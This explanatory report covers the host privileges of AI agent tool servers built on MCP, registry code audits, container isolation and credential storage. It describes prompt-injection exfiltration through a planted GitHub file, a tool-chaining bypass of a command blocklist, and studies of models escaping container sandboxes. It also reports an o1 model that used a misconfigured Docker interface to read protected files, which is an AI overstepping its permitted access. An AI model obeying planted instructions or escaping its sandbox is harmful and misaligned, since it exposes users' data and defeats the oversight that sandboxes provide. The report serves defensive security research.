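# Host privileges of AI agent tool servers: what audits found and whether sandboxes contain a subverted agent

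## Background: tool servers, host privileges and containers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other programs. The model only produces text, so it relies on a tool server to read files, run commands or query online services. A tool server is a small program that offers these actions as "tools" and performs them on request. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, lists Claude, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor among the products with built-in MCP support.

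Every tool server runs on a computer, called the host machine. The server's host privileges are everything on that machine that it can read, change, run or connect to. A server that manages files has to open files, so some privileges are necessary. But if the agent or the server acts against the user, it can misuse anything the server can reach. A sandbox is any barrier meant to limit that reach. People can measure how much access tool servers have in practice and whether a sandbox would contain a hostile agent.

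### The path of a request

The program that the user talks to, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, is the client application. (MCP's own documents call it the "host", which is not the host machine.) Suppose the user asks it for a summary of some meeting notes. In the account that Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, give of the exchange, it runs roughly like this:

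1. The client application sends the request to the model, along with a description of every tool on offer.
2. The model works out whether it needs a tool. If it does, it writes a structured call with the tool's name and the values to fill in, such as the path of a folder.
3. The client application turns the call into a protocol message and sends it to the right tool server.
4. The server acts: it opens the files, starts the program or contacts the online service.
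5. The result travels back through the client application to the model, which reads it and writes the answer that the user sees.

The choice of tool in step 2 depends on natural language. Shen and colleagues point out that a tool's description is free text, which the protocol does not validate, and that a model cannot reliably distinguish the data it retrieves from commands it should obey. Natural language is no longer involved by step 4, when the operating system handles a process's request to open a file without any information about what the user asked for.

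Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the client application keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent and gives each server only the context it needs, and no server should be able to "see into" another. These limits apply to messages and don't restrict what a server's process can open on the disk. A client application can use a protocol feature called "roots" to tell a server which folders to work in. The revision of July 28, 2026 deprecated roots in favour of tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's own configuration, though roots still work in that revision and will work in any other published within a year of it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Any folder limit, whether or not it is set through roots, works only if the server's code follows it or something outside the server enforces it.

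### Local and remote servers

A tool server can run on the user's computer or on someone else's. For local servers, the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specification has the client application launch the server as a subprocess and exchange messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that every process has. The operating system treats this subprocess like any other program the user starts, running it under the user's account with the user's rights. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises client applications to warn people that servers run with "the same privileges as the client". It recommends but does not require a sandbox with minimal default access. For applications that offer one-click installation, it requires a consent dialog that shows the exact command about to run. Li and colleagues contrast this with phones, where Android and iOS isolate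 apps from one another and check permissions while they run.

Local servers often need secrets too, such as passwords, API keys, tokens or private keys, which give access to whoever holds them. According to the glossary of Zuplo, an API gateway vendor, MCP's authorization rules do not cover the stdio channel, and servers using it should take credentials from their environment instead. The environment is the set of named values that a process receives when it starts. The software that launches the server determines how many of the user's other secrets the server also receives. By default, ExMCP, a client library for the Elixir programming language, passes only a short allowlist of values and any others the developer names explicitly, but it has a setting that passes the whole environment.

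A remote server works over the network, through a channel called Streamable HTTP. The messages mean the same on either channel, as the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies, but the process now runs on its operator's machine, and the host privileges are privileges over that machine. The user's exposure moves elsewhere, to the data inside each call and to any token that lets the server into the user's online accounts. A token that covers all files, all databases and administration opens all of them to a thief, which is why the MCP guidance wants servers to start with a minimal set of rights and ask for more when an operation requires it. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, adds that a remote operator can rewrite tool descriptions at any moment, whereas a local server changes only when the user installs an update. (Few users inspect what changed, Schneider concedes.)

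A local server can also listen for HTTP connections, which may let other programs on the machine reach it. A website open in the user's browser may also be able to reach it if the server doesn't check where requests come from. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires that check, and recommends that local servers accept connections only from the machine itself and authenticate every connection.

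### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The standard for judging a tool server's privileges is least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves an investigator who suspects misuse of a privilege with fewer programs to examine. A program that holds more privileges than its task needs is over-privileged.

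Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with the principle that a system should deny access by default and grant it only for a reason. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually shows up as a refusal, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access can go unnoticed for years. They offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Similarly, a tool server is not flawed just because it connects to the internet, since that depends on what the server is for.

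Local tool servers tend to fall short of least privilege because of ambient authority, the access a program has through the account or environment it runs in, without anyone granting it for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the problem to how most systems record permissions. They attach to each file a list of who may use it. In practice these lists name user accounts, because a list of individual running programs would need constant revision, so the system can't distinguish two programs running under one account. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no such system that assigned rights to individual processes. Operating systems have since added layers that restrict particular apps, but an ordinary subprocess on a desktop still gets most of its user's access.

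*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) illustrates what can go wrong with a "nearly true story". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept its compiler in a system directory. Its engineers wanted the compiler to record usage statistics there, so they gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The licence allowed the compiler to open that file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

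The compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. Checking file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who must supply such a token for the output file cannot supply one for the billing file, because the user was never given one.

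Least privilege alone would have fixed only part of this problem. A licence covering only the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection.

A tool server that reads files is much like the compiler. The path comes from the model, which may have picked it up from a web page or an email, while permission to open it comes from the user's account. Miller and colleagues regard confused deputy problems as inherent in ambient authority systems. MCP's security guidance uses the term for a narrower case, in which a server relays requests to an online service under one fixed identity and an attacker's client exploits consent that the user gave earlier for a legitimate client. The prescribed fix is to obtain and record consent for each client separately.

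### What a container separates, and what it shares

Containers are a common way to remove ambient authority from a program without rewriting it. A container is a process with a restricted view of the machine. It still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory, devices and the network. On Linux, several mechanisms restrict the container's view.

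Namespaces give the process its own version of things that programs normally share, including the list of running processes, the network interfaces and the file tree. *Docker Engine security*, from the documentation of the best-known container software, calls them "the first and most straightforward form of isolation". At the same time, Docker sets up control groups, which can cap the memory and processor time a container uses.

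Linux capabilities, which have little in common with Hardy's, divide the power of the administrator account, root, into separate rights, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. Docker withholds many of them by default, so a process running as root inside a container has much less power than one running as root outside it.

System call filters help protect the kernel. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, and the filter refuses calls that ordinary programs rarely need. Docker keeps a list of kernel bugs that its default filters, access rules and missing capabilities blocked. Many of them arose when Linux let ordinary users create certain namespaces. Namespaces are useful for isolation, but this change also exposed the kernel to more attacks by giving ordinary users access to system calls previously reserved for root. The list applies only if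 nobody has added capabilities or started the container in privileged mode, two of the settings that can cancel the isolation.

A new container can access only the files in its image, the package from which it starts. A mount gives it access to a folder, file or device on the host machine. A tool server that works on the user's documents needs a mount or copies of the documents. Whoever launches the container chooses what to mount, and mounting a whole home folder restores much of the access that namespaces removed.

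All of this depends on the kernel, which every container on the machine shares with the host. O'Reilly's *Docker security* calls the kernel a single point of failure, because a flaw in it could let a process break out and take over the system. An escape means reaching something on the host that the sandbox was meant to keep out of reach. Filters reduce how much of the kernel a hostile process can attack, but some of it has to stay open or the process could do nothing.

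A virtual machine is an isolated computer simulated in software. Unlike a container, it has its own kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Amazon's Firecracker creates "microVMs", virtual machines with very few simulated devices, which start quickly and leave less to attack. Google's gVisor isolates a container without a full virtual machine by placing an ordinary program, called a "user-space kernel", between the container and the real kernel. This program handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel, which is therefore still exposed to attack, but less so.

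Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that large cloud providers typically rely on microVMs or user-space kernels, while much open-source agent software and local developer tooling uses standard Docker isolation for performance and compatibility. People who run tool servers on a laptop therefore tend to have weaker isolation, if they have any. Marchand and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 200 weaknesses across the layers of container software, and in their own experiments models escaped through some of the known kinds.

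### How an agent becomes subverted

A subverted agent works against its user's interests. Planted instructions, a malicious tool server or the model's own misbehaviour can each subvert an agent, and the attacker has different means in each case.

Planted instructions are text that somebody leaves where the agent will read it, in a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. Shen and colleagues describe an incident from early 2025 in which a developer's assistant read a malicious file in a public GitHub repository and then used a second tool to send out data from private repositories. Whoever plants such text can use the tools already connected to the agent, with the user's credentials. They cannot run their own code on the host machine unless one of the tools runs commands or has a flaw that lets them do so. The GitHub attack used only the tools' normal functions, so it did not need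 to run code on the host or break out of a sandbox.

A malicious tool server that runs locally can do harm without the model's involvement, because its code has the user's rights as soon as it starts. Li and colleagues give the example of a plugin that claims to search local documents but steals the user's SSH keys, the private keys for logging in to other machines. The server can also write descriptions and results that mislead the model into misusing other servers' tools. A malicious remote server can mislead the model in the same way, but it has no direct access to the user's disk. Either kind may become malicious only after the user has installed it.

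An agent can misbehave without an attacker. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, warns in its guide to MCP security that a model may choose an action the user never intended. Marchand and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's documentation of its o1 model. During a security exercise, the model found a misconfigured Docker control interface on the evaluation machine and used it to read protected files. Such an agent can do anything its tools allow, across all connected servers, and can also look for ways to do more than they allow.

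A container around one tool server confines only that server's code. The model's instructions come from outside the container, through the client application, and the same model may be directing other servers that have no container. Marchand and colleagues instead study whether an agent with a command line inside a container can get out. Evidence about one arrangement may not apply to the other.

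### An example: summarising one folder

A small design decision can change the minimum privileges a tool needs. For example, a server that helps an agent summarise the files in one folder needs very few if it only reads the files and returns their text, leaving the model in the client application to write the summary. A server that wrote the summaries itself may soon need more, because the July 2026 revision of MCP also deprecated the feature that lets servers use the client application's model. The suggested replacement is to call a model provider directly, which requires a network connection and usually an API key.

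The table compares what the simpler version needs with what it gets. The default container is a Docker container with standard settings and the folder mounted. The hardened container has no root rights, special capabilities or unneeded network access, and its only host mount is the folder, which the server can read but not change.

| | What the task needs | Local process | Default container | Hardened container |
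|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read one folder | Read and change nearly everything the user can | Read and change the folder and the container's own files | Read the folder; no access to other host files |
| Network | None | The internet, the local network and services on the machine itself | Outgoing connections to the internet and often the local network | None |
| Processes | Its own | Start any program the user can; see and stop the user's other programs | Start programs from the image, often as root inside the container; see only the container's processes | Start programs from the image, without root rights |
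| Secrets | None | Keys and tokens in the user's files, plus any in the environment it receives | Any in the folder, the image or the environment that the launcher passes in | Any in the folder |

This server works just as well with the network cut off, because it communicates over standard input and output. The mount also removes most of the confused deputy problem. If a planted instruction leads the model to request the user's SSH keys, their path does not exist inside the container, so the server doesn't need a list of forbidden names.

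The hardened container cannot control text that has left it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. The container comes close to confining the server's code, which can send data out only in its replies, but it does not confine the agent. If one of the files holds a password, or an instruction planted by a stranger, the server will return it, and the model will read it with all its other tools still connected.

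## Scans of source code in public registries

A local tool server can usually reach most of what its user can reach. To find out how much of this access servers use, and how safely, several research groups have examined the servers' source code, most of which is public. A registry, the public catalogue from which users find and install servers, usually links to each server's code on GitHub. The researchers collect these links, download the code and run a program that searches it for particular functions or for patterns typical of security flaws. This method, called static analysis, examines the code without running it. It can cover thousands of servers in a few days, but it shows only what the code could do, not the account, container or network in which someone eventually runs the server.

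### Which functions the code calls

The July 2025 study by Li and colleagues is the early baseline. They compared the function calls in the code of 2,562 servers from one catalogue, MCP Market, with a list of sensitive operations. The list has four groups, including a "system" group that covers starting other programs, managing processes and changing environment settings. A server counts towards a group if its code contains at least one call from that group, so one server can appear in several groups.

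| Group of functions | Servers | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56.1% |
| System | 1,237 | 48.3% |
| Files | 613 | 23.9% |
| Memory | 25 | 1.0% |

Nearly half of the servers contained code that works with processes or the system environment. This matters because a tool that runs commands can turn planted instructions into new code on the host machine.

However, a function call shows that a server has a capability, not that it has excess privilege. Judging whether a server is over-privileged requires comparing the access it has with the access its task needs, and the scan measured neither. Many of the calls are necessary for the task. Of 22 servers for managing social media, 19 called network functions, and it is hard to see how they could post anything otherwise. Of 77 servers for security and testing, 62 called system functions. One case study describes a server that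 needs to run Git, the version control program, to publish blog posts. Its flaw is that it doesn't clean the input it passes along, which could let an attacker run other commands. The remedy is to validate that input, and a count of function calls can't show whether a server does so.

The count can also miss excess privilege. A server that runs under the user's account has permission to open the user's files even if its code never opens one, and an attacker who takes over its process gets the same permission. The scanner also skipped third-party libraries, so it did not count operations inside them.

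A table by Li and colleagues suggests that popular servers are more likely to call system functions than little-known ones. It shows such calls in 45% of servers with up to ten GitHub stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like), 68% of those with 101 to 1,000 stars, and 43 of the 47 with 1,001 to 10,000. Popular servers may be bigger programs that do more. Li and colleagues instead concluded that little-known servers make the most aggressive use of dangerous functions, because the table lists 1,837 "API calls" for servers with ten stars or fewer, far more than for any other group. But the table's totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study, so they evidently count servers, and the little-known group is the largest.

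Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar scan on a larger collection in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They gathered 16,950 distinct server entries from six marketplaces and excluded more than half as placeholders, inactive copies of other projects or entries without working code. Of the remaining 8,060, 4,095 (50.8%) called at least one sensitive function. About a third made network requests, 18% used functions that can run text as code, and 17% ran operating system commands. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 11.2% for servers that may call sensitive functions, which does not fit these counts, so the 50.8% deserves some caution.

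The 17% for commands is also far below the 48.3% that Li and colleagues found for system functions. Part of the gap is probably due to different categories, since the earlier study's "system" category includes environment settings and process management as well as commands.

### The August 2026 registry census

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched for weaknesses instead of capabilities and tried to cover a whole registry. In August 2026 the official public MCP registry listed 21,643 servers. Of these, 17,190 gave a usable GitHub address, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353, or 66.3% of the registry. Of the 2,837 servers that had a usable address but no obtainable code, 2,548 had repositories that no longer existed. Kraishan excluded all servers whose code he could not obtain from the percentages, because counting them as clean would have made the registry look safer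 than the evidence allows.

The scanner read up to 40 files per repository, skipped tests and demonstrations, and searched for 31 text patterns across eight classes of weakness. At least one pattern matched in 2,183 servers (15.2%). Kraishan then checked 42 warnings by hand from each class that produced any, to measure the scanner's precision (the share of its warnings that are correct).

| Class | What it covers | Servers flagged | Observed share | Precision | Corrected share |
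|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | Server open to other machines or websites, or with authentication switched off | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Outside library with no fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated outbound fetch | Requests to addresses the server has not checked | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | Input that may end up in a command or run as code | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
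| Ambient authority | Over-broad permissions | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure secret handling | Unsafe treatment of passwords, keys and tokens | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | A caller's token forwarded to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | Instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description | 0 | 0.00% | n/a | n/a |

The last column is the observed share multiplied by the precision. For ambient authority, the scanner flagged 127 of 14,353 servers, or 0.88%. Kraishan judged 10 of the 42 sampled warnings to be correct, a precision of 0.24. The corrected share is therefore 0.88% × 0.24 ≈ 0.21%, or about 30 servers. The 95% interval, based on only 42 warnings, runs from 0.12% to 0.34%.

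Precision tends to be high when a short piece of text is enough to confirm a finding, such as a missing version number, but is low when the finding depends on what the program later does with a value. For example, the word "command" next to an input doesn't prove that the program ever uses the input in a command.

Kraishan describes the corrected shares as lower bounds. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't account for weaknesses the scanner missed. Kraishan also counted undecidable warnings as false, and the scan may have missed problems in large projects because of the 40-file limit. To estimate the misses, Kraishan inspected 120 files that had produced no warning and found a real problem in two, or 1.7%. That is a share of files, and the census covered about 17 files per server. If the 120 files were typical, the share of servers with a missed weakness could be considerably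 higher. Both misses were cases of token passthrough, so the 0.54% for that class may be much too low.

Kraishan's ambient authority class covers only code in which a server grants itself an over-broad scope, so the 0.21% does not show that ambient authority is rare among tool servers. In the older, broader sense, practically every local server without a sandbox has ambient authority. No pattern in the server's code would reveal this, because the access comes from how the program is launched. Kraishan acknowledges in the introduction that an installed server can use its user's logins, files and place on the network.

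Network exposure is by far the most common of the eight weaknesses, at 9.57% before correction and 6.83% after it. Most of the evidence comes from three settings: listening on all network interfaces, which can make a server reachable from other machines; accepting requests from any website open in a browser; and explicitly switching authentication off. An outsider who reaches such a server could use its tools, and with them its privileges on the host machine. Kraishan blames the defaults in server templates and frameworks, and recommends defaults that allow only local connections, refuse requests from arbitrary websites, and require authentication unless a developer explicitly opts out. These are close to the MCP specification's existing guidance for local servers.

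A server whose code contains these patterns would be open if someone ran it as written, though a firewall might still block access to it. Kraishan contacted no live servers and so could not tell which ones were reachable. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which probed live servers, criticises static studies for this limitation.

Kraishan rates four of the classes as high severity: network exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning. Together they affect 11.1% of scanned servers before correction and roughly 7.6% after it, and nearly all of the corrected figure is network exposure. The uncorrected rate was 44.2% among the 308 servers that still declared SSE, an older network channel that MCP has deprecated, and 9.3% among servers with no remote address. Kraishan takes declaring SSE as a sign of older, less maintained code.

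### Servers that change after installation

A scan shows the code as it was on one day. Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote addresses, and that 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same.

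Much of the 40.6% must come from edited descriptions, which 36.4% of these servers had, and an edit may simply improve the description. Changes of host matter more for security, and 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client application can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server.

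A larger gap is that none of the registry's 72,606 version records includes the definitions of a server's tools. A server could gain a tool that deletes files, and the registry's data would look the same.

Local servers can also change without the user noticing. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, point out that npx, a common program for launching servers, fetches the newest version at every start if the configuration specifies the latest one. The new code then runs under the same account, with the same mounts and secrets, even though the user approved only the old code. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

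Someone else can also take over a listing. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts and 304 whose owners had renamed theirs, leaving the old account names free for anyone to register. Whoever registers one could place new code behind an existing listing. Registries can prevent this by continuing to check who owns the links they publish. Kraishan also recommends that registries record tool definitions with each version and require fresh consent when a remote address moves to a new host. Until they do, client applications can store the package's fingerprint and the host's name at installation and warn the user if either changes.

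Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with other servers that had several versions (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Kraishan suspects that silent changes and weaknesses both reflect immature development habits. The comparison doesn't adjust for code size, which is itself a strong predictor of findings. A silent change may be a warning sign that is easy to check for, but there is no evidence that it causes weaknesses.

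### Popularity as a sign of safety

Users who can't read the code often judge a project by its GitHub stars. In the census, the correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings was 0.008, indistinguishable from zero. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, though, at 7.5%. The second-lowest tenth had the highest rate, 18.6%, and Kraishan suggests that such servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers.

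That explanation can't be right, because Kraishan counts 7,156 servers with no stars, about half of those scanned. The lowest four tenths must therefore consist entirely of servers with no stars, so popularity can't explain a difference between those tenths.

Kraishan's regression is more informative because it compares servers of similar size and age. The odds of a high-severity finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, and the odds nearly doubled each time the number of files grew by a factor of about 2.7. Some of that increase may not reflect real risk, because more code gives a scanner more chances to match a pattern. Stars, size, age, recent maintenance, archiving and licence together explained very little of the variation in which servers had findings (pseudo-R² of 0.05).

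This is compatible with Li and colleagues' data, in which popular servers more often called system functions. A well-written server can still have a great deal of power over the host machine. That power may matter more for containment than the number of bugs in the server, because a subverted agent can misuse a tool that works as intended.

### Flaws in single tools and in combinations

Other scans have looked more closely at flaws in the code. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,899 servers, 343 from the official MCP collection and the rest from a search of GitHub. SonarQube, a general code checker, reported vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers, most commonly exposed credentials. A scanner built for MCP reported tool poisoning in 5.5%.

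Li and Gao examined whether a value that the model chooses can flow into a dangerous operation, a question closer to host privileges. They collected 67,057 entries from six registries in June and July 2025. For four of the registries, their program, MCPInspect, located the code behind each tool, ran the general scanner Semgrep and checked whether each suspected flaw lay inside a tool. It flagged 833 servers as vulnerable.

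MCPInspect flagged 833 of the approximately 31,000 servers from which it could extract tools, or about 2.7%. Dividing by all 67,057 servers would give 1.2%, but that total includes servers whose tools it could not extract. The rate ranged from 1.2% in the registry MCP Store to 4.4% in mcp.so. The 833 is the sum of four separate counts, so it may count a server twice if two registries list it. To check the warnings, Li and Gao read the code of 41 flagged servers from mcp.so and agreed with the program on 37 of them, a precision of 90%.

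Checking tools one at a time can miss flaws that appear only when an agent uses several of them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool refuses commands on a blocklist, but it checks only the text of the command, not the contents of any file the command runs. An agent can therefore write a forbidden command to a file with the first tool and run that file with the second. An ordinary analysis of function calls won't find this flaw, because neither tool calls the other in the code and they are connected only when the agent uses one after the other.

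Their system, SCAN-MCP, looks for such combinations in three stages:

1. It finds each tool and extracts the code behind it.
2. A language model suggests ways in which untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation, either within one tool or through something that several tools share, such as a file. Fixed rules discard chains without a plausible start, end or connection, and limit a chain to four tools.
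3. The model drafts a test for each remaining suggestion and predicts an effect that an analyst could observe. The result counts as a "report".

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers, containing 90,200 tools, that they collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. They took a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by source and programming language, and tried to reproduce all 150 reports for those servers in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed 124, a precision of 83%. For chains, they confirmed 19 of 20. Running only the last tool of each confirmed chain never produced the effect, so the combination was necessary in these cases.

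The 27,123 figure counts reports rather than vulnerable servers, and one server can produce many reports. The 83% may not hold for the whole collection, which produced 2.7 reports per server compared with 1.5 in the sample. Servers with at least 50 tools accounted for 31% of all chain reports but none in the sample, so SCAN-MCP's precision is unknown on the servers where chains are most plentiful. A more useful figure for prevalence is that 9 of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain.

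Checks inside individual tools can miss attacks that chain several tools together. One confirmed chain in a browser server combined the ordinary functions of opening pages, clicking and uploading files, and could send a file from the host machine to a web page controlled by an attacker. The maintainers first considered the report outside their security scope, then fixed the server's handling of upload paths about two weeks later. A sandbox around the server restricts the whole process, whichever tools the agent combines. If a file is not mounted in the container, no sequence of that server's tools can upload it from the container.

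### Why the headline rates differ

Published rates for "vulnerable" or "risky" tool servers range from a few percent to well over 80%. The highest is from Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), whose *MCP-in-SoS* reports at least one weakness in 86.0% of 222 Python servers. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal flagged nearly 8% in a preliminary audit in June 2025 (*What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers*). *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, reports a rate of 4.1% from the security company Trend Micro's scan of over 19,000 repositories.

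| Study | Population | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers with over 100 stars | Servers with any mapped weakness | 86.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 2,562 servers from one marketplace | Servers that call network functions | 56.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 servers left after filtering six marketplaces | Servers that call any sensitive function | 50.8% |
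| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the official registry | Servers with a high-severity weakness | 11.1% observed, about 7.6% corrected |
| VirusTotal | 17,845 GitHub repositories | Servers that may be malicious | Nearly 8% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | Servers with a general vulnerability | 7.2% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Over 19,000 repositories | AI-reported vulnerabilities that are exploitable | 4.1% |
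| Li and Gao | About 31,000 servers from four registries | Servers with a flaw inside a tool | About 2.7% |

The reported rates differ partly because the studies chose different servers. Kumar and colleagues took only projects with more than 100 stars, while the median server in Kraishan's census has one star. Popular projects tend to have more code, which gives a scanner more to find. Filtering also affects the rates. Guo and colleagues discarded more than half of their entries, and a study that kept such placeholders would report a lower rate for the same flaws.

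The definitions differ even more. Different studies count functions, suspected weaknesses, flaws in tools or possible malice. Oliveira and Fiser's 4.1% is the share of an AI system's warnings that turned out to point to exploitable flaws, so it reflects the reliability of the warnings more than the number of servers at risk.

The most common weakness that Kumar and colleagues found was missing authorization, in 154 of the 222 repositories. This is serious for a server on a network, but less so for a local server that exchanges messages only with the program that launched it. Path traversal, a flaw that lets a request reach files outside the intended folder, threatens the host machine more directly and appeared in 82 repositories. Zha and colleagues also count a tool that runs any command without checks as a flaw, although running commands is what a terminal server is for. Whether it is a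 flaw depends on who can influence the commands and what the process can reach, which can't be determined from the code alone.

Scanners can give different results even when they look for the same thing. Hasan and colleagues reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers. Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions in 18 of about 31,000, and most of those were demonstrations. Kraishan found none in 14,353, although text patterns like these would miss disguised instructions. The populations overlap too little to rule out a real difference, but differences between the scanners probably explain much of the gap. Scanner error can be large even within a single study. Kraishan's corrections showed that the raw scan overstated command injection by a factor of six, though it overstated unpinned dependencies by less than a tenth.

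Li and Gao's 90% precision and Zha and colleagues' 83% are based on different standards. Li and Gao accepted a warning if they could follow the value through the code to the dangerous operation without meeting a check. Zha and colleagues used a harder test. They had to make the predicted effect happen, and they counted a report as unconfirmed if they couldn't get the necessary login or service.

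## Scans for secrets and stored credentials

Many tool servers need a secret to access an online account, such as a code repository, a mailbox or a database. Scans of source code reveal little about these secrets, because the user normally supplies them after installing the server. Researchers have therefore read servers' setup instructions, checked the files that client applications leave on disk, and searched public repositories for keys that people uploaded by accident.

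Reports on scans for secrets tend not to distinguish between three conditions. A server may need a static key, which works until someone revokes it. A user may store a key in plain text, where any program that can open the file can read it. A key that still works may be publicly accessible. These conditions often occur together, but a user can keep a static key in an encrypted store and never publish it.

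### Where a secret can sit

| Place | Who else can read the secret |
|---|---|
| Source code or installed package | Anyone who can open the installed files; if the package is public, anyone on the internet |
| Plain-text configuration file | Every program under the user's account and, if the permissions allow it, other accounts |
| Environment variable | Programs that the server starts and usually any other program under the same account |
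| Container image | Anyone who can download or run the image |
| Mounted credential folder | Every program in the container, plus everyone who could already read the folder on the host machine |
| Vault | Programs that the vault admits, and any program that can read the server's environment afterwards |

A key in source code usually belongs to the server's developer, and everyone who installs the server gets a copy. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes published servers with working API keys for language models in their code, including a Gemini key in a server for Excel files. Strangers could use such a key at its owner's expense.

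Users' own keys are more often stored in a configuration file that the client application reads when it launches a server. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (April 2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, reports that the permissions on Claude Desktop's macOS file let every account on the machine read it. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a study for the identity management company Okta, found the same permissions on the default files of Cursor and VS Code.

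The permissions are probably not the main problem. Claude Desktop's file is in the user's Library folder, which other ordinary accounts normally can't open on macOS. Most personal computers also have only one user, and all of that user's programs can read the file even if other accounts can't. Those programs include any local tool server without a sandbox and malware that searches well-known folders for passwords. Trail of Bits recommends tightening the permissions only as "a final stopgap".

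Some users type a key into the chat for the model to pass on. The client application may then write it to a log, and Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs with the same open permissions. A program can also reveal a key to the model by printing it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributed 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found in skills, which are packages of instructions and code for agents, to debug logging. Such logging exposes credentials because agent software feeds a program's printed output to the model.

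A secret passed in an environment variable usually still comes from a file, and all of the server's code can read it. Shen and colleagues describe an attack in which a tool returns the whole environment, including keys for services unrelated to the task. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that some setup guides instead put the key in the command that starts the server. That is worse, because every user on a standard Linux system can see the full command behind each running program.

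Moving the server into a container changes who can read the key but doesn't hide it. Winterford and colleagues point out that Docker displays a container's environment variables to anyone with permission to inspect it. If the key is in the image, everyone who downloads the image gets it. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026), a scan of the public image collection Docker Hub, confirmed 199 live credentials, 81 of them for AI services. Two were GitHub tokens with no expiry date that could modify source code. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) reports 100,000 valid secrets in 15 million public images. Both scans covered images in general, not just those of tool servers.

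Mounting a credential folder keeps the keys out of the image and is convenient, because the standard programs for cloud services look for login files in fixed places. But the folder may hold logins for several accounts when the server needs only one. Making the mount read-only doesn't prevent theft, because a thief only has to read the files. Winterford and colleagues mention containers that take secrets from files on the host but don't count those containers, so their study can't show how common the practice is.

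A vault is an encrypted store, such as the macOS Keychain or the cloud service AWS Secrets Manager, that releases secrets only to authorized programs. Most servers can't query one, so two security companies wrote wrappers that fetch the server's key from a vault and then start the server with the key in its environment. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) presents the wrapper from Astrix, which sells credential management for AI agents, and *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* (Oliveira and Fiser) presents one from Trend Micro.

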